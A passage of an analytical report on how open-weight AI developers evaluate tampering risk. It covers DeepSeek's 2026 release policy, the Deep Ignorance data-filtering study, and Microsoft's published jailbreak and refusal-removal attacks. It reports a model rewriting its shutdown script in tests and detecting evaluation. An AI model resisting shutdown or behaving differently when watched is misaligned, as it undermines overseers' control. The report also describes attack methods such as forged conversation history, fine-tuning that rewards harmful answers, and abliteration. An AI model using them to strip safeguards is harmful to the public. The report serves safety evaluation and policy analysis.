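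Concordia also tested whether the model would let people shut it down. The model rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases without filters and in 12% with them. A month earlier, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had reported a similar finding from a Chinese AI-safety group. Concordia found that the model often detected that it was being tested in this way, and warns readers to interpret the results carefully. The model may behave differently in ordinary use.

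Concordia's two conditions correspond to DeepSeek's own service and an unaltered downloaded copy. Concordia worked through an interface and did not change the weights, so the evaluation does not cover a copy with its refusals removed. Concordia could have fine-tuned the public weights without DeepSeek's help, at some expense. Its results without filters show what a careless user, and perhaps a patient jailbreaker, would get, but they probably understate what an attacker could get by retraining the model.

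### The policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, about a week after Concordia's report, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks. The company reaffirmed that it would keep releasing weights, arguing that this speeds up research and lets outsiders check how a model behaves. The policy also describes when DeepSeek would make an exception.

DeepSeek will decide separately whether to offer a model as a hosted service and whether to release its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). This is a sensible starting point because a model may be safe enough to host behind filters that DeepSeek controls but too dangerous to release for download.

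DeepSeek first tests each model in four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down the model. According to Zhao 赵 (2026), in the Beijing News article *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, the company has to find out in each area what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards in the release channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If the company plans to release the weights, it must test the model again without its service-level filters.

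DeepSeek then compares the model with two reference sets. One contains the strongest models that anyone can download, and the other contains the world's leading closed models. The result puts the model in one of three tiers, separately for each risk area:

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek must do before releasing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Complete the ordinary safety assessment |
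| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | Analyse how close the model is to a red line, meet three further conditions |
| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | Show and record a safety margin below the red line, and get the ethics committee's approval |

DeepSeek sets the tier for each area and ignores overall rankings, so a model that reaches L3 in just one area, such as hacking, is subject to the L3 condition even if its general ability is mediocre.

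Cheng 程 (2026) sets out the three conditions for L2 in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, a report by the technology site Zhidongxi. DeepSeek must apply its safeguards strictly, preferring those that still work after release. It must complete the test without filters and consider releasing the model in stages. Its ethics committee must give explicit approval.

The red lines mark risks that DeepSeek would consider intolerable, and come from a framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to Guancha 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report, there are five red lines across the four areas. Each combines a setting in which people use the model, a source of threat and the abilities that would make the harm possible. DeepSeek may release the weights of an L3 model only if its analysis shows that the remaining risk is far enough below the red line.

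Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts but does not have to. ChinaTechNews adds that the staff who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release.

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will pause the release, substitute another version of the model, or remove the dangerous ability, according to Phoenix Tech 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

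### Switching off a filter and removing refusals

The test without filters is the part of the policy closest to DeepSeek attacking its own model. How useful it is against deliberate misuse depends on whether DeepSeek also removes the refusals trained into the weights.

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes testing without "service-level safeguards", and Zhao writes that DeepSeek turns off the protections in its service layer. Neither mentions adversarial fine-tuning or a helpful-only version, nor do the longer accounts by Cheng and ChinaTechNews. It is therefore unclear whether the required test covers these, and a model might pass it without facing the attack that FAR.AI used in 2025.

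Dombrowski and colleagues define a model's effective dangerous capability as the share of questions about a dangerous subject that it answers correctly, multiplied by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. A hypothetical model that answers 80% of the questions correctly would have an effective dangerous capability of 80% multiplied by its compliance rate.

| Version of the model (invented) | Requests it complies with | Effective dangerous capability |
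|---|---|---|
| Filter on, refusals intact | 2% | 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 |
| Filter off, refusals intact | 10% | 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08 |
| Filter off, refusals removed | 95% | 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 |

Turning off the filter makes the model look five times as dangerous. Removing the refusals then multiplies that figure by more than nine, and a developer who stops at the second row will miss this increase.

DeepSeek can assign the tiers by measuring ability with harmless questions, which the model would answer anyway, so the gap matters less there than when the company asks whether a model tends to use its abilities. Liu 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. This distinction is useful for assessing loss of control, where the worry is what the model might do unprompted. It can mislead when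 assessing misuse, because an attacker can retrain a model that refuses until it complies.

DeepSeek could close much of this gap with little extra work. Murphy and colleagues recommend that developers evaluate a model both before and after its safety training. DeepSeek has the earlier versions of its models, so it could test them without attacking anything. These tests would not show how much capability a skilled group could add through further training in biology or hacking, which was the more expensive half of OpenAI's study. Cheng reports that DeepSeek prefers safeguards that last after release, which suggests that it understands the problem.

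### How much the tiers would hold back

Concordia found the August version of V4-Pro weaker than the best open models in every area it tested. If DeepSeek's own tests showed the same, the model would fall into L1, and the company could release it under its ordinary procedure. The large drop in safety under jailbreaks would not move it to a higher tier, because the tiers depend on ability.

As with any standard based on marginal risk, the ceiling of L1 rises whenever another developer releases a stronger model. If a rival released a model that crossed a red line, DeepSeek could put a slightly weaker model in L1, where the red-line analysis is not required. The policy partly addresses this problem. Cheng reports that DeepSeek will record each model's cumulative and marginal contributions to risk, and will not release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

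At L2 and L3 the red lines work more like a limit on absolute risk. This improves on Thinking Machines' account of Inkling, which gave no level of danger that would keep the weights closed. The comparison with closed models may make DeepSeek more cautious than it intends, because outsiders can usually test closed models only with their safeguards on. Refusals may then lower the closed models' scores and make an open model look closer to the frontier than it is.

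### Judgement and secrecy

According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and does not promise to publish its full safety-margin analysis for the most capable models. Relying on judgement is the easier of the two choices to defend, because a company committed to a score might release a model that passed the test but worried its own experts.

Without a number, though, outsiders can't tell how wide a margin is, or whether the company would have accepted a smaller one for a model it badly wanted to release. OpenAI at least told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, though it kept them private. DeepSeek only has to record its margin internally, which could help a regulator who later demanded to see the record, but users can't check it. Publishing the size of the margin, like publishing OpenAI's thresholds, would be unlikely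 to help an attacker.

Cheng reports that the policy requires each model card to confirm that DeepSeek evaluated the model, name the risk areas, summarise the results, including any from outsiders, and give the reasons for the release. The policy lets DeepSeek decide how much a summary contains, so the company could follow it and publish either more than Thinking Machines did about Inkling's dangerous abilities or only a few reassuring sentences.

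The committee that approves a release is also made up of company employees, some from the product and operations teams. Liu doubts whether AI companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek's reputation rests largely on its open models, so withholding its best one would hurt the company.

It is unclear whether the policy is still in force. On 4 December, the day after publication, Guancha noticed that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, but gave no reason for its removal. Readers' saved copies were still circulating. DeepSeek may have removed the document to correct it, or because it had reconsidered the policy. The model card for its next open release should show which, since the policy requires the card to include the confirmation and the reasons for publishing the weights.

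## Deep Ignorance: a developer releases models and publishes attacks on them

DeepSeek's policy favours safeguards that still work after release. One candidate is filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves the model with little dangerous knowledge for an attacker to recover. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on biology. The team, mainly from the UK's AISI and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds and studies open models, trained several language models from scratch, attacked them, and published the models with the results of the attacks.

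O'Brien and colleagues cite research suggesting that fine-tuning usually makes only shallow changes to a model's existing capabilities, which helps explain why refusals are so easy to remove. If the model never learned the harmful material, the attacker has to teach it, which takes suitable texts as well as computing power.

### How the filter worked

The team used WMDP-Bio instead of trying to define truly dangerous knowledge. WMDP-Bio is a public test of about 1,200 multiple-choice questions on biology that someone planning a biological weapon would need to understand first. The facts it tests are fairly harmless in themselves, so the team could publish more about its work than OpenAI did about gpt-oss.

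The filter had two stages. The first searched each document for about 6,000 terms that are common in papers on these subjects and rare elsewhere. About nine in ten documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed. In the second stage, a small language model checked the rest and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), the last 50 billion of which included more high-quality and specialist text. The "strong" filter used only the word search and removed every flagged document, about 8% to 9% of the total. The "weak" filter added the second stage for the last 50 billion tokens, which roughly halved the share of documents removed there. The team compared these models with one trained on unfiltered data, with the same design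 and amount of training, so any difference in the models' knowledge should come from the data.

Always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scored 46%, against 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. On the remaining multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models protected by circuit breaking, another defence that disrupts a model's internal processing when a dangerous subject comes up.

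Filtering had little effect on general tests of knowledge and common sense, although the strong filter slightly lowered one score. That drop is small for a filter that removes one training document in twelve. But the finding only covers abilities outside biology. A word search this broad presumably also removes a good deal of ordinary medicine and biology, which would be a real loss in a model meant for students or doctors.

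### What the models withstood

In the main attack, the team fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered subject, updating the weights about 10,000 times. The text closely matched the test questions, which favoured the attacker. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's. Circuit breaking failed after a small fraction of that training. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several hundred updates or fewer had been enough to undo earlier defences.

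| Attack | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the filtered subject | Scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's | Failed early |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | No effect on the filter | Failed quickly |
| Interfering with the model's internal signals | Held when the model saw no options, did poorly on multiple choice | Held better on multiple choice |
| Putting the answer in the prompt | Failed | Held, when combined with filtering |
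| Fine-tuning and putting the answer in the prompt | Failed | Failed, even when combined with filtering |

An ordinary user who fine-tunes a model on unrelated text for an innocent purpose could remove circuit breaking by accident, but would not give a filtered model the knowledge it lacks.

The team gave the models 1,000 questions, each with a passage in the prompt that contained the answer. The filtered models then did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. Many AI systems now search the web, so an attacker could supply the missing information this way without training the model. O'Brien and colleagues played down this risk in a footnote, reasoning that someone with a search tool could find the information without the model.

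O'Brien (2026) has since changed his mind, writing in a forum post from autumn 2026 that he had focused too much on the chatbots of the time. He knows how to code but still gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that run his experiments. Someone who can look up a laboratory procedure may likewise get a lot of help from a model that can plan the work and find mistakes in it.

The team also tried training models on false information about biological threats, hoping to make the subject harder to learn later. This slowed the attack slightly at best and often raised the models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar with the subject's language, which helped them guess.

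### The attack budget

Since enough further training can undo any safeguard in the weights, a useful claim of tamper resistance has to include how much training the attacker did and how much of the safeguard it undid. Before the fine-tuning attacks, filtering and circuit breaking looked about equally good. If the team had released its models without attacking them, users would not have known that one defence could withstand much more fine-tuning than the other.

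In a blog post about *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI distinguishes tamper resistance from "tamper-robustness". It does not expect filtering to survive unlimited fine-tuning on good data, but hopes it will hold off people with little data. It also invites others to attack the released models and look for cases where filtering does worse than the team's experiments suggest.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a fine-tuning run like O'Brien and colleagues' own attack costs about $50, and conclude that someone who already had the data could reverse the filter for less than $100. They treat 10,000 steps as enough to restore the lost knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues stopped at that point, before the filtered models had caught up. The cost of restoring the knowledge fully is therefore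 unknown, but it is unlikely to be prohibitive because, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, anyone able to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more at very little extra cost.

The data may cost more. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help. Nobody has measured how good the data has to be. Only the first attacker has to pay, because they can post the retrained model for everyone else, as people already do with models whose refusals have been removed.

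Some of the publicity left out these limits. The University of Oxford, which took part in the study, quoted Casper saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". But the team's own attacks had raised the models' scores. O'Brien now worries that the paper painted "a too rosy picture" and thinks it should have stressed that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models.

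### What the team released

The team released the filtered and unfiltered models, versions with circuit breaking, and its code for filtering and testing. "In an abundance of caution", it held back the documents that the filter had removed. Withholding them probably doesn't hinder other researchers much or add much protection, since anyone can run the published filter on similar text.

The attacks probably did not affect the decision to release the models. The team stopped training them once they could answer half of the WMDP-Bio questions. They were weaker than other open models of similar size, so an attacker would have gained nothing new even if the filter had failed completely. A company with a leading model would risk much more by reporting a failure as frankly.

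### Defences that failed under other people's tests

Developers of earlier defences had also tested their own work, but their encouraging results did not last. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a training method called TAR and described it as the first to withstand its developers' attacks. The developers wrote in the abstract that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

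Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), a team from Princeton and Google, then examined defences of this kind, including TAR, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that tests can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is, and advised researchers to limit their claims to well-defined threats. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison partly because Qi's team and others had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's ordinary abilities.

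Researchers led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI built a common set of tests, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), and ran nine attacks on 21 open models. For each model and attack, they tried many variations and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's general ability by no more than a tenth. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model's worst result scored above 0.74.

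Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened with ReFAT, circuit breaking, CRL, TAR or latent adversarial training. TAR lowered the worst result by 0.12, but the hardened model scored only 0.18 on a test of general ability, compared with about 0.45 for the ordinary model. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences (Booster, CRL, CTRL, RSN-Tune, SDD, T-Vaccine and TAR) to three models themselves. None of the defences resisted all the attacks while keeping the model useful.

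They also tried a much weaker attack, limited to 64 steps. When they tuned Booster to resist it, the attack raised one model's harmfulness score to only 0.07, compared with 0.56 without the defence. Full-strength fine-tuning still raised the score to at least 0.82. If a developer reported only the first result, readers would badly overestimate the defence, even though the report was accurate.

An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model at all. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and SEAM, a defence meant to ruin a model's general ability if someone fine-tunes it for harm. With two simple attacks, one of them abliteration, they report raising the success rate from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, abliteration alone had these effects on three sets of harmful requests:

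| Test | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% to 85% | 2% to 73% | 5% to 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% to 97% | 0% to 96% | 4% to 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% to 97% | 1% to 93% | 29% to 33% |

SEAM gave little protection. TAR did better, but the model was already giving harmful answers to 29% of the HarmBench requests before the attack, so "below 10%" does not hold for every case. The paper also gives inconsistent HarmBench figures for TAR after the attack, 77% in one place and 33% in another.

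These rates count a request as answered if any of 96 variations of the attack worked. A single variation chosen at random achieved very little against SEAM, but ten that the researchers picked through testing, as a patient attacker could, worked almost as well as all 96.

Kuo and colleagues conclude that such defences leave harmful knowledge in the weights, where simpler attacks can reach it. Filtering should avoid this weakness, but Kuo and colleagues tested no filtered models, and Hossain and colleagues studied only defences based on refusal. Their results therefore support filtering only indirectly.

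### Later tests of filtering

Maiwald and colleagues, some of them at AISI, removed viral proteins from the training data of protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text. This filtering made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at tasks involving viruses, but hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all the lost performance and cost no more than about $80.

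*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also reports that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on filtered data needed 7,000 times as much computing power as one trained on unfiltered data to reach the same level in the unwanted subject. An attacker who has the missing text would not need that much computing power, because they can train the model on the subject directly.

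Another recent experiment suggests that filtering is much weaker. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the training data for models of up to about 1 billion parameters. Fine-tuning the largest model on about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, raised it to the level of an unfiltered model. The models in *Deep Ignorance* stayed below the level of an unfiltered model after fine-tuning on about 3,000 times as much text.

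Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the words of medical papers, while O'Brien and colleagues asked about particular facts. A model can probably get better at predicting the papers partly by picking up their style. Medicine also overlaps heavily with the ordinary biology that Glarou and Jaggi left in the training data, and their models were smaller. A developer therefore can't assume that the 10,000-step figure applies to another subject or model.

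Glarou and Jaggi also went beyond filtering by adjusting the model at intervals during the original training to make it worse at medicine. The attacker then needed about 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as many as with filtering alone, while the model's general abilities suffered only a little. But 2.1 million tokens is still not much text for an attacker to find.

### Why halving the data did little for gpt-oss

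OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, and found the model no worse at biology than o4-mini. Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". In an earlier post, O'Brien found this hard to reconcile with his own results and similar ones from Anthropic. Both findings can be right, mainly because halving the data is much milder than removing nearly all of it.

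Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's score rises by 3 points every time the amount of relevant text doubles. Halving the text costs 3 points, which a noisy comparison could easily miss. Removing 99.9% of it undoes about ten doublings and costs 30 points:

loss = 3 × log₂(original amount ÷ remaining amount)

Real learning is less regular, but a model that meets the same fact in many documents can still learn it from half of them.

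The studies also made different comparisons. O'Brien and colleagues trained matching models that differed only in their data, while OpenAI compared two separate products, whose other differences may have hidden a small effect. Some of OpenAI's tests involved finding mistakes in laboratory work, where a large model trained to reason can use general biology to make up for missing facts. A reader of O'Brien's post similarly objected that a clever enough model might work out the filtered knowledge for itself. O'Brien now thinks aggressive filtering "may work for a time" but expects it to stop working as models improve.

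Moonshot AI has since tried filtering on a leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to limit its hacking ability rather than its knowledge of biology. The company did this before the planned release of the model's weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It removed material on cybersecurity from the training text and the practice tasks. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that the model scored 81% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. Kimi K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor.

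Moonshot gave a figure for the unfiltered version, so readers can see how much the filtering achieved. O'Brien considers the effect weak. An attacker who fine-tuned the released model would have only 9.5 points to recover, and could do a lot of harm without recovering any.

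## Microsoft publishes attacks on its own and other firms' models

Microsoft releases open-weight models under the name Phi, and its security researchers regularly publish attacks on AI models. In March 2025 they described an attack that worked on Phi-4 and on most of the other companies' models they tried. In February 2026 they showed how to remove refusals from 15 open-weight models, none of them Microsoft's.

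### A jailbreak that worked on Phi-4

The first attack appeared in *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think*, a post from Microsoft's security response centre by Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of the company's cloud service, Azure. This jailbreak gives the model a false record of the conversation so far. In a paper with the same title, Russinovich and Salem (2025) tested it on 11 harmful or forbidden tasks, such as writing ransomware. They tried each task up to five times, counted it as a success if any attempt worked, and checked the answers by hand.

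The attack worked on Phi-4 in seven of the 11 tasks, including one that the paper marks in brackets without explanation. Most of the other models did worse. The attack worked on both versions of Llama 3.1 in every task, but failed in every task on the much older Llama 2. Microsoft openly showed its own model's weakness by using Phi-4 for the only worked example in the post and the paper.

Microsoft advised companies that offer models as a service to keep the conversation record on their own servers, or to sign it cryptographically so they can detect changes. It pointed out that ChatGPT and its own Copilot already keep the record and are not vulnerable. It also recommended filters and named the ones it sells through Azure.

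This advice is little use to someone running a downloaded copy of Phi-4. Microsoft conceded that the problem is hard to fix in open models, because the user controls everything the model receives. Russinovich and Salem suggest building a signature check into the model, but an attacker with the weights could probably remove it with further training. The post mentions no change to Phi.

Microsoft also added an automated version of the attack to PyRIT, its free toolkit for testing AI systems. Anyone can use it to test their own chatbot or attack someone else's.

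### Whether other companies had a warning

Microsoft does not say in the post or the paper whether it told the other companies before publishing. SecurityWeek's *New CCA Jailbreak Method Works Against Most AI Models* mentions no warning either.

When Microsoft announced a jailbreak called Crescendo in April 2024, it wrote that it had "quickly shared" its findings with other AI vendors. It also urged anyone who found a flaw in an AI platform to follow responsible disclosure practices. In June 2024 Microsoft announced another jailbreak, Skeleton Key, and said it had shared the research with the affected vendors before publication. The affected models included Meta's Llama 3, an open-weight model.

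Microsoft may have warned companies privately in 2025 without mentioning it. A warning would have been useful because the vulnerable models included closed ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those companies could have changed how their services handle conversation records before the attack became public.

### Fifteen models and one training example

*GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes an adversarial fine-tuning technique that takes a training method developers often use to improve a model's behaviour and makes it reward harmful answers instead. A single training example was enough to remove most refusals.

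The 15 models have between 7 and 20 billion parameters and come from six families: OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama, Mistral's Ministral, Alibaba's Qwen, and the smaller "distilled" models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. OpenAI had fine-tuned only the larger gpt-oss model for harm, so the results for gpt-oss-20b fill part of a gap:

| Set of harmful requests | Original gpt-oss-20b | After training on one example | Abliterated copy |
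|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry-Bench | 13% | 93% | 70% |
| AdvBench | 0.2% | 94% | 98% |
| HarmBench | 0% | 96% | 98% |
| JailbreakBench | 0% | 91% | 96% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.2% | 46% | 18% |

The figures show how often the model gave a harmful answer, except on StrongREJECT, which gives partial credit for partial compliance. On Sorry-Bench, compliance rose to at least 60% in each of the 44 kinds of harm it covers, although the training example concerned only one fairly mild kind. None of these tests measures how much gpt-oss-20b knows about biology or hacking.

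The attack seems to change more than the refusals. When the team asked a Gemma 3 model to rate the harmfulness of 100 requests from 0 to 9, its average rating was 7.97 before the attack and 5.96 afterwards. The team also attacked a safety-trained version of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1. The share of sexual requests that produced a harmful image rose from 56% to nearly 90%, but the attack had a weaker effect on violent and disturbing images.

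### How much usefulness the models lost

An attack that makes a model answer everything is worth little if the answers become nonsense. Russinovich and colleagues therefore combined compliance and usefulness in one score:

overall score = share of harmful requests answered × (usefulness after the attack ÷ usefulness before)

A model that answered 90% of harmful requests but kept only half its usefulness would score 45%. The new attack averaged 81% with a larger training set and 79% with one example. Abliteration averaged 69%, and TwinBreak, an earlier method that removes weights linked to safety, averaged 58% on the models its code supported.

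Some models were damaged more than the average shows. After training on one example, seven of the 15 models lost 10 points or more on a test of following instructions, including a distilled DeepSeek model that fell from 58.6% to 25.0%. With the larger training set, no model lost more than 8 points on that test, though one Ministral model lost 19 points on school mathematics. An attacker who wants a model that still works well would therefore often do better with more data.

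The new attack's advantage over abliteration is also smaller than the average scores make it look. The team used abliterated copies that others had posted on Hugging Face, and some of the Ministral copies were badly broken. One scored 1.7% on school mathematics, while the original scored 84.8%. Excluding the four Ministral models reduces the new attack's lead from 12 points to about 4, by a rough calculation from the published scores. Abliteration did better on both Qwen 3 models. So for most of these models, attackers already had a free method that worked nearly as well.

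### Phi's absence

Phi is not among the 15 models, and Russinovich and colleagues do not say why. They say they omitted results from TwinBreak for gpt-oss and Ministral because TwinBreak's public code does not support those models.

The team did not test Phi 4 reasoning, and the model's size cannot be the reason. According to Microsoft's *Phi 4 reasoning*, it has 14 billion parameters, well within the range the team tested. The team also included other reasoning models. It may have picked the families that people customise most, but it does not say so.

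Phi would very probably have lost its refusals too, since all 15 models from six developers did. Leaving it out conceals little about Phi, but it did spare Microsoft some bad publicity. CSO Online's *Single prompt breaks AI safety in 15 major language models* (2026) named models from all six families but none from Microsoft.

The omission became more relevant a month later, when Microsoft released the weights of another Phi model, which has 15 billion parameters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Microsoft could have tried its working attack on the new model with little effort, but it does not appear to have published such a test. NVIDIA's copy of the model card for Phi-4-mini, an earlier model, reports that safety training improved refusal rates and resistance to jailbreaks, but neither measure covers tampering.

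### What Microsoft withheld

Russinovich and colleagues acknowledge in a short impact statement that people could misuse the research to weaken open models, but say they hope exposing the problem will lead to safer models. They do not release their code, but may give researchers access on request.

Neither the paper nor Microsoft's blog post about it mentions any warning to the six developers. None of the six appears to have responded publicly. CSO Online quotes two industry analysts but nobody from the companies whose models failed.

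| | Jailbreak, March 2025 | Fine-tuning attack, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's own model | Phi-4 gave in on 7 of 11 tasks | Absent, no explanation |
| Other companies' models | Open and closed | Open only |
| Warning to those companies | None on record | None on record |
| Attack code | Public, in PyRIT | Private, possible access for researchers |
| Main advice | Protect the conversation record and add filters | Test safety again after customising a model |

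Microsoft does not explain why it published the code for one attack and withheld it for the other, but the choice makes sense. A chatbot's operator can block the jailbreak and needs a way to test the fix. Code for removing refusals from downloaded weights would mainly help people who want a model that doesn't refuse.

Withholding the code probably gives only modest protection. The paper describes the method in enough detail for an experienced team to rebuild it, whereas OpenAI left out most of what a team would need to repeat its specialist training of gpt-oss. *HarmRLVR* (2025) had already described a similar attack four months before Microsoft's paper, which does not cite it.

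### Testing a rival's model

A company that attacks its own model has reasons to stop early, because a bad result can delay a launch, put off customers and attract regulators. A company that attacks a rival's model has none of these worries and may benefit from a dramatic result, so it is likely to try harder. The extra effort helps in a test meant to find the worst case, where the usual danger is trying too little.

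The same incentives are a problem when the company decides which models to test and how to present the results. It can leave out its own model and let readers assume that its model is safer. It also has less reason to worry that people will misuse what it publishes, because the public will probably blame the developer of the altered model. Anthropic included its own models when it tested GLM-5.3, but only closed ones. Microsoft left out Phi but did not claim that Phi would do better than the models Microsoft attacked.

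Microsoft also has mixed interests in publishing these attacks. Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, offers Phi alongside other companies' models and guardrails, according to a Microsoft product update. Evidence that built-in refusals are fragile may help sell filters, but it also makes some of the models on such a platform look less safe. Microsoft had exclusive rights to distribute OpenAI's commercial models on Azure, according to Briefly's *Microsoft boffins show LLM safety can be trained away*, a summary of a news report on the paper. The team attacked this partner's gpt-oss as well as competitors' models. Microsoft has also retrained another company's model, DeepSeek's R1, and released the result as MAI-DS-R1, according to Microsoft's page on Hugging Face.

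Including Phi would have removed most of the doubt about motive. It would also have given Phi's users a result they could act on.

### What people who customise models gain

A business that retrains an open model for its own work normally checks whether the model has improved at that work, but it may not check whether the model still refuses harmful requests. It should, because Microsoft's results show that a model can lose nearly all its refusals while its scores on most ordinary tests barely change.

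Microsoft ran the same attack on six model families and showed that they all share the weakness. If it had attacked only Phi, customers might have decided to switch suppliers. The individual developers had little reason to run such a comparison themselves. The resulting advice is to test safety alongside ability whenever a team adapts a model, which takes little effort and applies to every open model, including Phi. Sakshi Grover of the research firm IDC told CSO Online that companies should keep customising models, but with controlled processes and continuous safety tests.

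The experiment is weaker evidence about the accidental removal of refusals. Russinovich and colleagues deliberately rewarded harmful answers, which no ordinary business would do, so their results cannot show how often normal customisation removes refusals. The attack also requires training the model on a prompt, which some reactions to the paper blurred. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research, for example, spoke to CSO Online of a model losing its guardrails through "just a manipulative prompt".

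Publishing such attacks can also help people build defences. In *Bait*, Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to remove the refusals from gpt-oss-20b through Thinking Machines' Tinker service. They estimated that such an attack could cost as little as $20. They also designed a defence in which the provider checks whether a customer's training setup favours harmful answers and, if so, trains the model against those answers instead. An attacker who knew about the defence could not reliably defeat it. Huang and colleagues say the defence also applies to an earlier one-prompt attack, which appears to be Microsoft's.

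Their defence works only while the provider controls part of the training, so it cannot protect downloaded weights. But they tested it against an attacker who knew about it, which was unusual. *One Step to the Side* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15 recent defences against harmful fine-tuning and found that their developers had mostly tested them with fixed attacks, which were not adapted to get around the defence.

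## What other developers report, and what rules ask of them

OpenAI and Thinking Machines tested their open models with the refusals removed and wrote about the results, which is unusual. Many companies that release weights publish nothing on the subject, so the best-documented cases make the industry look more careful than it probably is.

To measure how common such reports are, Casper and colleagues read the documentation of the most popular model from each of ten organisations. These were the ten with the most downloads on Hugging Face, as of 15 October 2025, among those that had released a general-purpose language model that year. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported tests under tampering. Six of the ten mentioned selecting training data with safety in mind, some in no more than three sentences. None mentioned training for tamper resistance, releasing a model in stages, or a way to trace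 copies. The team also checked six image and video models commonly used to make deepfakes and found no tampering tests for those either.

The count records only whether a topic comes up, so one vague sentence qualifies as a mention. It also covers the most popular models, not the most dangerous, and some of the ten are so small that few people would expect a study like OpenAI's. Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing. Developers may not have run such tests, may have run them without reporting it, or may lack good methods for them.

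### What the recent documents contain

Google, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have released much stronger models since that count. The table compares their documentation with Casper and colleagues' results for Alibaba, NVIDIA and an older Z.ai model. A dash means no test was reported.

| Model | Date | Test with refusals removed | Method | Published numbers | Part played by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
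| Google, Gemma 4 | April 2026 | Not reported in the safety section | Filters off, refusals intact | None on safety | Not reported |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Not reported on the model card | — | General ability only | Two government bodies tested hacking, refusals intact |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Not reported on the model card | — | Hacking ability | Security partners had early access, no findings on the card |
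| Z.ai, GLM-4.5 | 2025 | Not reported | — | — | — |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 | 2025 | Not reported | — | — | — |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron-Nano | 2025 | Not reported | — | — | — |

The rows for Alibaba and NVIDIA show only what they reported in 2025, and both have since released newer models. The ten organisations in the count did not include Mistral or the Allen Institute, which makes the OLMo models, so the count is not evidence about either of them.

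Google says in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) that it ran all its safety tests without filters, to see how the model itself behaves. It reports "minimal policy violations" at every model size and large improvements over Gemma 3, but gives no figures. The policies cover child abuse material, dangerous instructions, explicit content, hate speech and harassment. Like DeepSeek in its test without filters, Google tested the model as downloaded, but not a copy altered to remove its refusals.

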